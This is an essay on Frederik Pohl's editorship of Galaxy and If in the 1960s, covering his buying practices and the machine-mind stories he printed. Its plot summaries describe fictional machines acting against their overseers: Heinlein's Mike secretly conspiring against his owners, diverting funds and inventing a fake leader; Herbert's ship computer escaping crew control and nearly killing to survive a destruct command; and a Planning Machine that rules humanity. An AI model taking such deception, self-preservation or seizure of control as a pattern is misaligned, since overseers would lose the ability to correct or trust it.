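# Frederik Pohl's editorship of Galaxy and If and the machine-mind stories they ran

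## How Pohl came to edit Galaxy and If, and how he chose stories

Frederik Pohl (1919–2013) was an American science fiction writer, editor and literary agent. From 1961 to 1969 he edited two magazines, Galaxy and If, which printed many machine-mind stories in those years. In these stories a computer or robot thinks, wants or decides, or the characters try to find out whether it does. The best known is Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which If ran in March 1967. Pohl was well informed about computers, and he also wrote about them himself and published the work in his own magazines. How far the stories he printed reflect his own views on machine intelligence depends a good deal on how he bought them. His choices were partly a matter of taste and partly a matter of money, deadlines and a job he had partly inherited.

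He came to that job with more experience than almost anyone in the field. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Pohl, Frederik*, he was active in fandom in his teens and by 1940 was editing two cheap magazines, Astonishing Stories and Super Science Stories, where he published much of his own early work. After the war he was agent to many of the genre's leading writers. In the 1950s he made his name as a satirist, above all with *The Space Merchants*, which he wrote with C. M. Kornbluth and which Galaxy serialized first. It describes a crowded future dominated by advertising agencies.

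### The two magazines and the handover from Gold

H. L. Gold launched Galaxy, the senior of the two magazines, in October 1950 and paid writers three cents a word when most competitors paid one. He wanted psychology, sociology and satire more than engineering, and within a year or so Galaxy stood with Astounding (later renamed Analog) and The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction at the top of the American market. Its printer, Robert Guinn, bought it in 1951. In 1959, after the magazine boom had ended, he put Galaxy on a bimonthly schedule, raised the cover price and cut the writers' rate to a cent and a half. Circulation fell from about 90,000 to about 80,000 over the next two years.

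If, also known as Worlds of If, was seven years old when Guinn acquired it in 1959, and had a respectable second-rank reputation. Gold became its editor too, and used it for experiments and for writers who were not yet established.

Gold had agoraphobia and ran Galaxy from his apartment, mostly by telephone. Towards the end of the 1950s Pohl was helping him, and at times did everything, including writing the editorials and blurbs and dealing with the printer. A taxi accident in 1960 left Gold too badly hurt to go on, and Pohl took over in the first half of 1961.

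Sources disagree on when Pohl became editor, because he took on the work and the title at different times. The masthead of *Worlds of IF* for January 1960 lists Gold as editor and Pohl as "feature editor". Galactic Journey, a present-day fan blog written as if from the period, gives June 1961 as the first issue of Galaxy with Pohl as managing editor. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates his editorship of If from November 1961 in its entry *If*, and his editorship of Galaxy from that December in its entry *Galaxy Science Fiction*, which adds that he had already been looking after Galaxy for most of the year. Author Wars' *Frederik Pohl*, a bibliographical page, lists him as Galaxy's managing editor until June 1962 and as full editor only from that August. At If, he was still "managing editor" in *Worlds of IF* for May 1962, but was "editor" by *Worlds of IF* for January 1964.

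So Pohl may have picked a story published in 1960, and Gold may have bought a story that didn't appear until early 1962. Most of the relevant machine-mind stories appeared well after that, and the uncertainty hardly affects them.

### What he could pay, and for what

Both magazines were losing money when Pohl began. He asked Guinn to raise Galaxy's rate back to three cents a word, and Guinn refused. Pohl then bought enough acceptable material at the low rate that he could pay a few authors the high one. Galactic Journey describes the same plan from the reader's side, with the better unsolicited manuscripts filling out the issues while Pohl waited for the big names to come back. Guinn eventually gave in, and Galaxy settled at three cents, while If stayed at one.

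A 5,000-word story therefore earned its author $150 at Galaxy and $50 at If, so writers had good reason to try Galaxy first. Pohl considered Galaxy the leading magazine of the two and kept the better stories for it. Pay was low everywhere. In a 1979 remark reprinted by the publisher Baen, Pohl estimated that he had paid all his contributors a total of about $250,000 in thirty years of editing.

Because *If* paid a low rate, Pohl used it for new writers, experiments, whims and adventure stories. In his memoir *The Way the Future Was* (1978), he recalled that he found it more fun to edit than *Galaxy* and that readers seemed to agree. It was also the first of the two to show a profit.

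Publishing new writers became a policy. An editorial in the May 1962 Worlds of IF relayed a suggestion from Theodore Sturgeon, then the magazine's feature editor, that a livelier letter column might produce more of them. He had observed that many writers first published around 1940 had started by writing letters to the magazines. Soon afterwards a letter from a reader, Clayton Hamlin, prompted Pohl to promise a first story by a new writer in every issue, which committed him to printing one whatever the quality of the submissions. The series began in September 1962 with Joseph L. Green's "Once Around Arcturus", and its most notable discovery was Larry Niven, whose "The Coldest Place" appeared in December 1964.

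Pohl also sought out famous names. The contents page of *Worlds of IF* for November 1961 already lists E. E. Smith, a favourite since the 1920s, and Arthur C. Clarke. Pohl later got a new novel in Smith's Skylark series, A. E. van Vogt's first story in fourteen years, and three serials (novels printed in parts over several issues) by Robert A. Heinlein. These brought back older readers. For younger readers, *If* had monsters on its covers, a chatty letter column and a column on fandom. The magazine historian Mike Ashley has suggested that *If* was aimed at people who had discovered science fiction through *Doctor Who* and *Star Trek*.

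Pohl also had a lot of pages to fill. Going by cover dates, he edited 74 issues of *If* and 51 of *Galaxy*, and from 1963 to 1967 he edited a third magazine, *Worlds of Tomorrow*, as well. *If* went monthly in July 1964. He could hardly have filled that many pages only with stories that expressed his own convictions, and a popular series, which supplied a dependable story every few months, must have been very attractive. *If* ran several, including Fred Saberhagen's stories about the berserkers, automatic warships built to destroy all life, which make up a large part of the machine-mind fiction of these years.

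### Pohl on editing

Pohl stated his editorial principles most fully in a February 1977 interview, which Truesdale (1977) published as *Classic Frederik Pohl Interview*. He had left the magazines almost eight years earlier and was choosing books for Bantam, so he spoke in general terms and gave few examples from Galaxy or If.

Pohl said there were many ways to be a good editor, but the one he admired was to have decent taste and follow it until enough readers turned up who shared it. He thought editors should go out and talk to writers and suggest ideas to them rather than wait for submissions. He also thought they should take chances on work nobody else would print, and change their minds when a writer did something they had always believed was wrong and it worked. His example was Samuel R. Delany's *Dhalgren*, a very long novel that he published even though it broke several of his rules.

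On the same evening, Pohl said he hated Perry Rhodan, a space-adventure series that another editor was selling very successfully, and so could not possibly edit it. This suggests that he had to like a story in some way before he could publish it. But he also said he liked some kinds of story he did not know how to write, including colourful space adventure. Whether he liked a story evidently depended on whether he thought it worked. Nothing in the interview suggests that he asked whether its picture of the future was right.

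Pohl also told Truesdale that he preferred magazines to book publishing because a magazine was a one-man show. No committee chose the stories, so the contents pages are evidence of his own thinking. He was also free to publish his own work, and he said he would do so if another editor gave him trouble over a manuscript.

How Pohl edited stories after buying them is less clear. Gold had been notorious for rewriting them. According to a Kirkus review of an anthology of Galaxy stories and contributors' memoirs, Philip K. Dick stopped writing for the magazine because Gold added scenes and characters and made downbeat endings upbeat without telling him. Dick returned only after Pohl took over. The review also mentions that Robert Silverberg and Harlan Ellison had complaints about Pohl, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes his habit of changing authors' titles indiscriminately. Pohl defended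 Gold's right to make changes, telling Truesdale that everyone knew Gold did it, that writers who minded could sell elsewhere, and that editors may run their magazines as they like. The words in If or Galaxy, and especially the titles, may therefore not be purely the author's.

### Sales, prizes and the end

If's circulation rose from 64,000 in 1965 to 67,000 in 1967, a small gain, though among the science fiction magazines only Analog did better. Galaxy held steady between 73,000 and 78,000 in the middle of the decade, still below its circulation under Gold in the 1950s.

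If also won the Hugo Award for best professional magazine three years running, from 1966 to 1968. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugos, so the award reflects what committed fans like. Galaxy never won it under Pohl, even though eight stories from his Galaxy won Hugos, against three from his If, going by the award lists in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Visions of Paradise's *Frederik Pohl and the Galaxy/IF era* (2009), a post by a longtime reader, attributes If's success to Heinlein's popularity. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction allows that this may have helped but also points to the running series, which gave readers an attachment to the magazine itself. Two of If's three winning stories, Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and Ellison's story, are about machine minds, so Pohl's readers plainly enjoyed the subject.

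In March 1969, while Pohl was at a symposium in Rio de Janeiro, Guinn sold the magazines to Universal Publishing and Distributing. Pohl had already been thinking of going back to writing, and he resigned within days of getting home. The last issues under his name are dated May 1969. Galaxy's circulation dropped by almost a third, from 75,300 in the year ending October 1968 to 51,479 in the year ending October 1969. If's dropped from over 67,000 to under 45,000 over the same period.

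### Computer fiction when he took over

To judge whether Pohl's magazines were unusual, we need some idea of what others were printing. Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, surveyed stories about computers just as Pohl was starting as editor. Ascher's *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* appeared in December 1962 in Computers and Automation, a magazine for people who worked with computers.

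The oldest theme Ascher found was the machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", from the 1890s, a chess-playing automaton loses a game and strangles its inventor. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an artificial brain builds colossal robots to conquer the world. Ascher thought this was no longer a major theme by 1962. She suggested this was because computers, unlike robots, usually cannot move, and because many writers had adopted Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human being and must obey orders unless obeying would cause such harm. She cited only one modern story in which consciousness comes up, Robert Sherman's "Problem for Emmy" (1952), where a computer begins, uninstructed, to type "Who am I?" over and over.

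In a related group of stories, humanity destroys itself with the help of its technology. In J. Anthony Laguna's "The Predicting Machine", the United Nations asks a computer about the year 2200 and learns that there will be one world under God because the human race will be extinct.

Most of the stories, though, were about people and their responsibilities:

- Creative work belongs to humans, who lose the knack if they hand it over. In Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads* authors smash the "wordmills" that produce all fiction, then discover that they cannot write. In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" a man rediscovers arithmetic with pencil and paper, to general disbelief.
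- Somebody decides whether a computer does good or harm. The designer in Clarke's "The Pacifist" builds in a circuit that answers military problems with insults. In Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" the chief programmer of a police state brings it down by planting an imaginary rebel in its records.
- Computers do exactly what they are told. One omitted detail in a program throws a whole railroad into confusion in Anton Lee Baker's "They've Been Working On...".

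The other stories mainly extended uses of computers that were already foreseeable. In Asimov's "Franchise", a computer works out the result of a national election by questioning a single voter. In Milton Weiss's "Computer Bergerac", a shy programmer uses a machine to court a woman. Ascher was pleased that these stories were so close to real projects, and her own worry was also practical. She argued that once someone has written the program and chosen which facts count, the person who makes the "final" decision is only taking the last obvious step.

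A magazine that kept printing stories about computers with wills of their own, hostile or friendly, was therefore returning to a theme that an informed reader had just declared out of fashion. The comparison is imperfect because Ascher left out most robot stories, and much of what Pohl bought was about robots or robot warships. She also more or less admitted that her list was whatever she had to hand. Of its 28 works of fiction, six had appeared in Computers and Automation itself and four came from a single 1954 anthology. Eight had first run in Astounding, one in Galaxy and five in If. Four of those five date from 1955 and 1958, when If's first publisher, James L. Quinn, was editing it, so the magazine was running computer stories well before Pohl arrived. The fifth, Leiber's "The 64-Square Madhouse", about a computer entered in an international chess tournament, was the lead novella in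 Pohl's May 1962 issue.

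## Computers and robots by other writers, 1962 to 1966

### A chess computer

Fritz Leiber's "The 64-Square Madhouse" (1962) is about the first grandmaster chess tournament to admit a computer. Each of the ten players plays every other once. World Business Machines built the computer, which everyone calls the Machine, and put up the prize money in the hope of publicity. An elderly grandmaster named Krakatower explains most of what is going on to Sandra Grayling, a reporter who knows nothing about chess, and so to the reader. IanO pointed out on a computer-chess forum, in *Fritz Leiber's "The 64-Square Madhouse"*, that many of the players are caricatures of real masters. The world champion Votbinnik, for instance, is plainly Mikhail Botvinnik.

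The Machine searches the likely continuations to a depth of eight moves, four for each side, and scores each final position by captured pieces, progress towards checkmate, control of the centre and other factors. It then makes the move that leads to the best score. Krakatower compares it with a real IBM program of 1958 that searched four moves ahead. When Sandra asks why a machine a million times faster searches only twice as far, he explains that the possibilities multiply with every move. Leiber's numbers are about right. If a player usually has about thirty legal moves, searching four moves deeper takes 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, times as much work.

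The Machine never makes an oversight within that depth, but it can't calculate any further. Beyond that, it depends on its programmer, Simon Great, a psychologist who once contended for the world title. The rules forbid him to change the program during a game, even when play stops overnight, but he may change it between games. Before the fourth round he guesses that Votbinnik will use his favourite opening, and loads the Machine with the standard published variations. It plays its first eleven moves instantly from memory, which leaves it about six minutes for each later move instead of four. Against another opponent it spends more time on harder positions. The grandmasters gradually realize that they are playing against Great's programming and should look for its weaknesses, as they would study a human opponent's habits.

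The Machine loses three games. Lysmov, a Russian, works out how it values the pieces and that it is now looking ten moves ahead. He steers the game into a line where it wins his queen on the tenth move and he checkmates it shortly afterwards, just beyond the range of its search. (Chess programmers later named this weakness the horizon effect.) Krakatower is losing his game when the Machine breaks down. The repairs use up 50 minutes on its clock, and it then has to make fifteen moves in ten minutes, which it does very badly. In the last round Willie Angler, a brash young American, wins by exploiting a mistake in the latest edition of the standard openings manual. He plays into a variation for which the manual recommends a terrible thirteenth move, and the Machine makes that move from memory. Great had feared something like this and had kept the openings out of the program until the loss to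 Lysmov forced him to use them.

The Machine finishes level with one of the Russians, half a point behind the joint winners. It doesn't want anything, though people keep attributing feelings to it. Grabo, a nervous Hungarian, throws away a winning position, reads on its display that he had bad luck, and feels that even the Machine is sorry for him. Krakatower brings up "Moxon's Master", Bierce's story of the murderous chess automaton, and asks Sandra whether she imagines the Machine strangling its opponents. So Leiber knew the old theme that Ascher thought had gone out of fashion, and he used it for a joke. At the end Great predicts that future grandmasters will be human-computer teams, and Krakatower worries about the players who won't be able to afford a computer.

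Gold may have bought *The 64-Square Madhouse*, but Pohl liked it enough to include it in his 1966 anthology *The If Reader of Science Fiction*, which Author Wars lists among the story's reprints.

### The first berserker

*If* printed Fred Saberhagen's "Fortress Ship", now better known as "Without a Thought", in January 1963 (Author Wars, *Fortress Ship*). In the story, a war machine called a berserker, the size of a small American state, is drifting towards some defenceless colonies. Its makers are long dead and nobody controls it, but it still carries out their orders. People believe that random atomic decay inside it determines its tactics, so no opponent can predict them. Saberhagen is vague about whether it has a mind. He calls its war "unconscious", then a page or so later describes it as "in some electrical way conscious" of its accumulated damage.

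Two small human ships are holding the berserker in place until a third arrives, since only three together can destroy it. Del Murray, a computer specialist, is alone in one of them with an aiyan named Newton, an animal like a large dog with an ape's forelegs. The berserker has a beam that stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning or predicting, without the victim noticing. The beam works for about two hours and then can't be used for about two more. The berserker cannot tell whether the beam is affecting Del, so it proposes by radio that they play a simplified version of checkers, and it will attack if he starts playing like someone who can't think.

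Newton can match a picture to an object and carry out a drilled routine, but can't learn anything abstract. Del first plans to draw every position on a card, with an arrow for the best move, and have Newton copy the arrows. He and the commander of the other ship both see that Newton would play the same perfect move every time, while a person new to the game would make mistakes and improve, so the berserker would know that it was facing an animal with a set of instructions.

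Del's solution is a set of small boxes and some coloured beads:

1. While he can still think, he makes a box for each position Newton might face, a couple of hundred in all. The berserker has insisted on moving first in every game, which cuts the number down. On the lid he pastes a diagram of the position, with an arrow of a different colour for each possible move.
2. He puts six beads of each of those colours in the box.
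3. On each turn Newton finds the box whose diagram matches the board, pulls out a bead without looking, and makes the move shown by the arrow of that colour.
4. Newton leaves the bead out until the game is over. If the scoreboard shows a loss, he throws away every bead he used in that game. Otherwise, presumably, he puts them back.

Suppose a lid shows three arrows, and the orange one marks a bad move. Newton has a 6 in 18 chance of drawing orange the first time. After one loss with orange, the chance drops to 5 in 17, and it keeps falling until no orange beads remain. Good moves also lose beads when a later blunder turns a win or draw into a loss. That is presumably why Del starts with six beads of each colour. The later blunders disappear first, and after that the good moves stop leading to defeats.

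Newton loses the first four games and eventually gets a draw. After more losses and draws, every game is a draw, as between two perfect players. The berserker turns its beam up and tries different settings, but the play only improves. It is still trying when the third ship arrives, and the humans destroy it.

The berserker takes learning as proof of a working mind, but the plot depends on learning being possible without one. Del is babbling in his chair, Newton is only matching pictures, and the boxes have no mind. Del had to work out every position and every legal move in advance, but the boxes no longer hold his judgement of which moves are best, because that is now learned through play.

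In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built such a device from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses, and Martin Gardner described it in *Scientific American* in March 1962. Saberhagen wrote his story that summer. He doesn't say where he got the idea, but Gardner's column seems a likely source.

### How Pohl made it a series

Saberhagen (1977) recalled in *The Berserker Story* that the bead computer was what mattered most to him. He had plotted the story and written much of it before he thought about the enemy, and he made up the berserker on the spot when he needed one. Pohl wrote in his acceptance note that he liked the berserker ship "very much" but was "not quite as fond of the rest of the story", because the ship offered more colour and drama than a checkers game could. He also changed the title from "To Move and Win" to "Fortress Ship", which Saberhagen never came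 to like. Fifteen years later Saberhagen joked that his new story "The Smile" might be published as "Fortress Face".

This is unusually direct evidence of what Pohl wanted from a machine-mind story. The story gave one of the clearest accounts of machine learning in the fiction of the time, but Pohl asked for more of its monster, which Saberhagen had barely thought about. In later notes and in person, he urged Saberhagen to keep going and solemnly told him that a connected series was the surest way to fame. When "Stone Place" arrived, with the berserkers apparently close to extinction, Pohl worried that Saberhagen meant to end the series.

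Fred Saberhagen's berserker story "Goodlife" appeared in Pohl's third magazine, *Worlds of Tomorrow*, in December 1963, according to *Dark Worlds Quarterly*, which calls the first story in the series a minor puzzle piece and thinks the series really gets going with the second. *Worlds of If* ran "Stone Place" in March 1965, "The Face of the Deep" in September 1966, and "Berserker's Prey" in June 1967. Saberhagen counted eighteen stories by 1977. The series could go on indefinitely because the berserkers repair themselves, build more of their kind, and never change their purpose.

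### A computer that has to become conscious

Frank Herbert's "Do I Wake or Dream?" took up well over half of Galaxy's August 1965 issue, and Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, August 1965* lists it as a complete novel. Herbert expanded it into *Destination: Void* the following year. The starship Earthling is carrying frozen colonists to Tau Ceti. An "organic mental core", a living human brain wired into the ship, was supposed to run it. When the story opens, the core has gone insane and the crew have killed it. They now have to run everything by hand, which they can't keep up for long. The project's directors, on the Moon, suggest that they make the ship's computer conscious, which they all believe is impossible.

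*Herbert's Wake* (2020), a blog post on the magazine version, notes that everyone aboard is a clone, that earlier attempts to make a conscious machine ended badly, and that the directors consider this seventh crew expendable. In the book, according to O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* (1981), the directors designed the ship to fail, and Tau Ceti has no habitable planet. Researchers at the moon base had drifted away from the problem of consciousness as if they didn't want to face it, so the directors arranged for a crew who would die unless they solved it. They also wanted the work done far from Earth.

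It isn't obvious that a ship needs a conscious computer. *Herbert's Wake* treats the premise as silly, since a thermostat controls a house's temperature without a mouse brain inside it. Bickel, the engineer who leads the work, answers this in the book. A thermostat deals with a disturbance that its designer foresaw, but a program that could deal with anything would need an instruction for every possible danger, and nobody can write such a list. Del Murray could do so for his miniature checkers, where he had a box for every position. Bickel concludes that the ship needs something that can judge from too little information, and he assumes, without really showing it, that this requires consciousness.

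According to O'Reilly, Bickel's method has three main parts. First, he adds circuits that cancel some of the computer's instructions at random, so that it no longer follows fixed rules. This would make an ordinary computer produce garbage, but the ship's radio system can already reconstruct a damaged message by comparing 500 copies of it. Bickel connects that system to the computer, which then fills in gaps and picks out what matters, much as human attention does. Finally, he links his own brain to the machine and feeds both the same bursts of signal, hoping to copy the pattern of his consciousness into it. The computer announces that the universe has no centre, and turns itself off.

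At this point Flattery, the ship's chaplain and psychiatrist, presses a hidden destruct button. The directors had assigned him to kill the machine if it became dangerous. In O'Reilly's account of the book, the command to die finally wakes the computer, because it now has an existence it could lose. The computer instantly moves the ship to Tau Ceti instead of blowing it up. It turns a barren planet into a paradise and tells the crew that they must decide how to worship it.

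The magazine version ends on the same demand. *Herbert's Wake* reports that in this version the computer nearly becomes a killer in self-defence when it discovers what Flattery can do, but that his religious influence on it over the years saves the crew. The computer may therefore have picked up the idea of worship from him. The crew can no longer control it, and the story ends before anyone finds out whether it is kind.

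Pohl gave most of an issue to the magazine version, in which the ship's doctor decides that an enzyme from the prostate gland must be the secret of consciousness. But the blogger found that version hard to read, and Judith Merril, reviewing the book in 1967, found much of it unreadable.

### Mike

Four months later *If* began serializing Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which ran from December 1965 to April 1966 (*Is The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress Heinlein's All-Time Greatest Work*, 2019). In the novel, a computer becomes conscious without anyone trying to make it so. In 2075 the Moon is a penal colony that grows grain for Earth. The Lunar Authority, which runs the colony, uses one big computer for the telephones, air, water, payroll and the catapult that launches the grain, and has kept adding memory and processing units as it finds more jobs for the computer. At some point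 the computer has enough hardware, and it wakes up.

Only the narrator, Manuel O'Kelly Davis, notices. He is a freelance computer technician, one of very few on the Moon. He names the machine Mike, after Sherlock Holmes's brother Mycroft, and in a passage reproduced on BingeBooks' *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* page he describes himself as "Mike's valet from day he was unpacked". Mike is lonely and wants to understand jokes. He has issued a janitor an absurdly large paycheque because he thought it was funny. Manuel agrees to go through a list of jokes and explain which ones are funny.

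When Manuel falls in with a group of revolutionaries, Mike joins too, mainly because his friends are involved and it sounds interesting. He puts their chances at one in seven. He runs their secret telephone network, diverts the Authority's money to them, and invents a leader, Adam Selene, whose voice and video image he produces. In the war that follows, he uses the catapult to bombard Earth with rocks. The Authority still officially owns him, but in practice Mike does what he likes. The three people who know about him can ask and advise, and they mostly trust his calculations.

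The Moon wins its independence, but after Earth's last attack Mike stops talking, though the computer still does its routine work. At the end of the book, Manuel misses his friend and still calls him when nobody else is around. He never learns whether the damage left too little hardware for a mind or something else happened.

Gizmodo's *Heinlein's The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress Goes Dismayingly* criticizes the novel for making Mike close to omnipotent and having him solve most of the otherwise insurmountable problems. The criticism is fair, since it is hard to see how the revolution could succeed without him, and Heinlein spends little time on what would happen if Mike got bored or changed sides.

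Herbert's and Heinlein's accounts of how a machine becomes conscious could hardly both be right. In Herbert's novel it takes a desperate crew, a copied human mind and the threat of death, while in Heinlein's it happens by itself once a computer is big enough, and the owners don't notice. Pohl started printing Heinlein's novel within half a year of Herbert's, so he clearly wasn't using his magazines to promote one theory of machine consciousness.

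### Other roles for a thinking machine

Philip K. Dick's "Oh, to Be a Blobel!", which Galaxy ran in February 1964, has a shabbier machine than these four. George Munster is a war veteran who took on the body of an amoeba-like alien to spy, and he still turns back into one for part of every day. He takes his troubles to Dr. Jones, a robot psychoanalyst that starts up when he puts a twenty-dollar coin in the slot. Dr. Jones introduces him to an alien woman with the opposite problem, and they marry, not very happily. The characters treat confiding in a machine as an ordinary paid service.

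Very few of these stories resemble the oldest plot in Ascher's survey, in which a conscious machine turns on its makers. The berserkers are still carrying out their makers' orders. Herbert's computer comes closest, but it looks after its crew. Only Mike conspires against his owners, and Heinlein expects readers to cheer him on.

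## Pohl's own computers in his own magazines, 1963 to 1968

Pohl also printed his own fiction, which is more direct evidence of his thinking than the stories he bought, at least where he wrote alone. Two of these works center on a single computer involved in everyone's life. In the Starchild novels, which he wrote with Jack Williamson for *If*, the computer rules humanity. In *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, which he wrote by himself for *Galaxy*, it takes people's orders and bills them.

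### The Planning Machine

*The Reefs of Space*, the first Starchild novel, ran in *If* from July to November 1963. It takes place a few hundred years from now, when farming has exhausted the soil and the population has reached 13 billion. A huge underground computer, the Planning Machine, runs the Plan of Man and decides what each person will do. The highest-ranking human, the Planner, makes sure people carry out its decisions.

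The hero, Steve Ryeland, is a mathematician who finds out what the Machine does with people it considers useful and with people it doesn't. Sandy Ferber's review of *The Reefs of Space* for Fantasy Literature recounts his story. Three years before the book opens, the authorities arrested him for having "unplanned interests". They have questioned him ever since about strange words that mean nothing to him, because parts of his memory are missing. He wears a metal collar full of explosive, which any security officer can set off with a radar gun and which also explodes if tampered with. The authorities have to reset it once a year, so even if he escaped, he would presumably have less than a year to live.

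The Machine then picks Ryeland to help invent a space drive that works without expelling anything, which Newton's third law forbids. He is making progress when an underground railway tunnel that depended on a force field he had invented collapses. The Machine decides that he is no longer worth keeping as a mathematician and sends him to a Body Bank in Cuba, a pleasant resort where surgeons remove the residents' organs and limbs, a few at a time, for use in other people. The food and water contain tranquillizers, so he stops eating and drinking to keep his head clear for an escape.

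The Machine has one use for Ryeland's brain and another for his kidneys, and it moves him from the first to the second when its calculations change, though it doesn't seem to hate him. People have also learned to treat each other impersonally. Ryeland's companion Oporto, who is brilliant with numbers, can remember a woman as 837552 but not her name.

The Machine is still in charge at the end of the novel, and it now approves the exploration of the Reefs, small worlds beyond Pluto built up by tiny organisms that fuse hydrogen. According to Fantasy Literature, both the Machine and the Planner turn out to be less bad than they first appeared. Ryeland never quite makes up his mind about the Plan. He keeps insisting that he is loyal to it, but later says that it has enslaved humanity.

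### The people who serve it

The sequel, Williamson and Pohl's *Starchild*, ran from January to March 1965 and gives more attention to the Machine's servants. Someone calling himself the Starchild has threatened the Plan from space and shown that he can put out suns. By the final instalment, the Machine is giving insane orders, and guards have seen a glowing golden man at its manual controls, changing settings, erasing miles of tape and reversing connections.

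People carry out the orders anyway. On Venus, an officer receives what look like routine instructions, sets a dial, turns a switch, and floods forty thousand acres of reclaimed land with brine. Two underground trains collide because of bad routing orders, killing six hundred people. Nobody seems to have been responsible for checking whether orders made sense.

The Plan puts explosive collars on people it doesn't trust. The Machine's most devoted servants, the acolytes, have a metal plate in the forehead and carry a linkbox, a black cube with a plug that fits the plate. They speak to the Machine in a language of sung tones, and when they plug themselves in, it rewards them with total rapture. Major Boysie Gann, the hero, has felt this only once and already finds it harder to resist than any drug. He smashes a linkbox before he can give in.

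The linkbox belonged to Sister Delta Four, who used to be Julie Martinet, the woman Gann loved. When they find her brother's body, she calmly calls him the brother of Julie Martinet, "the brother of this body". She tells Gann that his one experience was a poor imitation of what the Machine gives its true servants, because it has never opened its mind to him. When he asks if she means its actual thoughts, she says that it is perhaps something of that sort, and that he cannot know.

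An acolyte believes that the Machine has a mind, but she is addicted to it and is hardly a neutral witness. The narrator is more careful about machines' feelings, and describes a spaceship's guidance system that has found its landing place as "in whatever state passes in a machine for satisfaction". This passing joke is one of the few places where the narration itself touches on whether machines have feelings.

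The villain of these chapters is a man, General Wheeler, who has shot Sister Delta Four to get rid of a witness and accused Gann of being the Starchild to improve his standing with the Planner and the Machine. She recovers and reports him. The Machine orders his arrest, then hers, the guards' and even the Planner's, and Wheeler kills the Planner while escaping. He justifies the Plan by arguing that people are naturally evil and only force makes them good, but he stops obeying as soon as he sees a chance of power. He means to find the Togethership, a lost warship with another Planning Machine locked in its hold, and rule through that machine. Williamson and Pohl keep describing him as machinery. He nods like a metronome, and his knees are as stiff as the linkages of an engine.

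Gann doesn't want to destroy the Machine either. He wants to clear up the damage first and then perhaps use it again, without "letting it use us".

People are therefore more to blame in *Starchild* than in the first book. Somebody sabotaged the Machine, Wheeler lied to it, and its staff had stopped thinking about what it told them. But the Machine shares the blame across the series. As far as the first book's plot shows, nobody had tampered with it when it sent Ryeland to the surgeons as part of the Plan's normal operation.

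### How much of this is Pohl's?

Nothing in the novels shows which partner thought of the Machine. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits Williamson with clear action and Pohl with an economical style, which doesn't help much in tracing the ideas. Williamson had already written about machines that take over human life for people's own good, in "With Folded Hands" (1947). Pohl had his own precedent in *Wolfbane*, which he and Kornbluth published in *Galaxy* in 1957. Its alien robots use humans as components in their machines, and the Machine's acolytes, with their forehead plates, are a milder version of that idea. Either man could have thought of the Planning Machine, and they may well have worked it out together.

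The series also had to work as an adventure serial, with monsters and a cliffhanger at the end of each part. Pohl put it in *If*, where he put most of his adventure stories, and brought it back for a third novel, *Rogue Star*, which began in *If* for June 1968. The books are decent evidence that he thought rule by computer made a good story and was willing to put his name to one in which the computer isn't simply the villain. They are a risky basis for inferring his political opinions or his view on whether such a machine would really think.

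### The joymaker

*The Age of the Pussyfoot* is better evidence, since Pohl wrote it alone. *Galaxy* serialized it from October 1965 to February 1966. Charles Forrester dies in a fire in 1969, doctors freeze his body, and he wakes in 2527 with a quarter of a million dollars. Some summaries date the fire to 2027, but *The Age of the Pussyfoot, by Frederik Pohl*, a post on the book blog From the Heart of Europe, found 1969 in both the magazine and a paperback.

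Forrester's most important possession is his joymaker, which looks something like a small sceptre. The novel describes it as a telephone, credit card, alarm clock, small bar, library and secretary in one. He talks with it, and it calls him "Man Forrester". It takes messages, orders meals and goods, pays for them and looks things up. It can show where another person is, if that person allows it. It also senses his pulse and breathing, and in an emergency it can give him drugs from its own supply or send for help. Children have their own joymakers, which teach them.

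The joymaker is a radio link to a central computer, which does almost all of this work. The computer interprets the request, finds the answer, moves the money or chooses the drug. Pohl got the idea after seeing one of the early time-sharing systems. Large computers were then extremely expensive, and a single person typing at one would have left it idle most of the time. Time-sharing connected many people at separate terminals, often by telephone line, and the computer worked for each of them in turn for a fraction of a second. If thirty users each needed a fiftieth of a second of work, it could serve them all in six-tenths of a second, and each would feel that he had the machine to himself. Pohl replaced the wires with radio and the keyboard with speech, and made the terminal small enough to carry.

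This was a long way from the computer in *Gladiator-at-Law*, a novel Pohl wrote with Kornbluth ten years earlier. H. J.'s 1997 profile of Pohl quotes a scene in which a television producer plans a gladiator show by simulating it in miniature, a good guess about what computers would be used for. But while Forrester only has to ask for what he wants, the producer's assistant first has to put the whole design on punched cards, which engineers then turn into pictures.

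Pohl also thought about what jobs such a network would create. Forrester's girlfriend, Adne Bensen, is a "reacter", who tries new products and reports through her joymaker how she feels about them. The central computer has data on her psychology and on how many customers she represents, and uses her reactions to predict how well each product will sell. Asimov's "Franchise", in Ascher's survey, applied much the same idea to elections.

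### How Forrester gets into trouble

Even with all this help, Forrester misunderstands almost everything. The morning after a party, the joymaker tells him that a woman whose name he doesn't recognise wants to reach him, and that a Martian has taken out a licence to hunt him. Both statements are true, but he understands neither. The woman is Adne, whom he met at the party and knows by another name. The Martian is offended, possibly because Forrester trod on his foot, and may legally kill Forrester if he pays for the revival. Forrester learns what a hunting licence is when the Martian and his friends beat him badly enough to put him in hospital.

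The computer handles his money the same way. When he asks for something, it pays, and it need never mention the price. The ordinary twentieth-century breakfasts he likes are luxuries in 2527, and most of the joymaker's services also cost money, so he soon spends nearly all his fortune. He takes a well-paid job minding machinery, then learns that radiation has put all his predecessors in the freezer. He leaves in the middle of a shift, despite the joymaker's warning, and the fines take everything he has left, including the joymaker. He ends up among people who use coin-operated joymakers at the tables of cheap restaurants.

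On this evidence, Pohl was interested in what happens to someone who depends on a computer system without knowing its rules. The joymaker isn't malicious and has no apparent wishes of its own, and at the factory gate it gives its user good advice. Heinlein's Mike also ran the telephones and the payments, but he was conscious and lonely. From December 1965 to February 1966, Pohl was serializing both stories.

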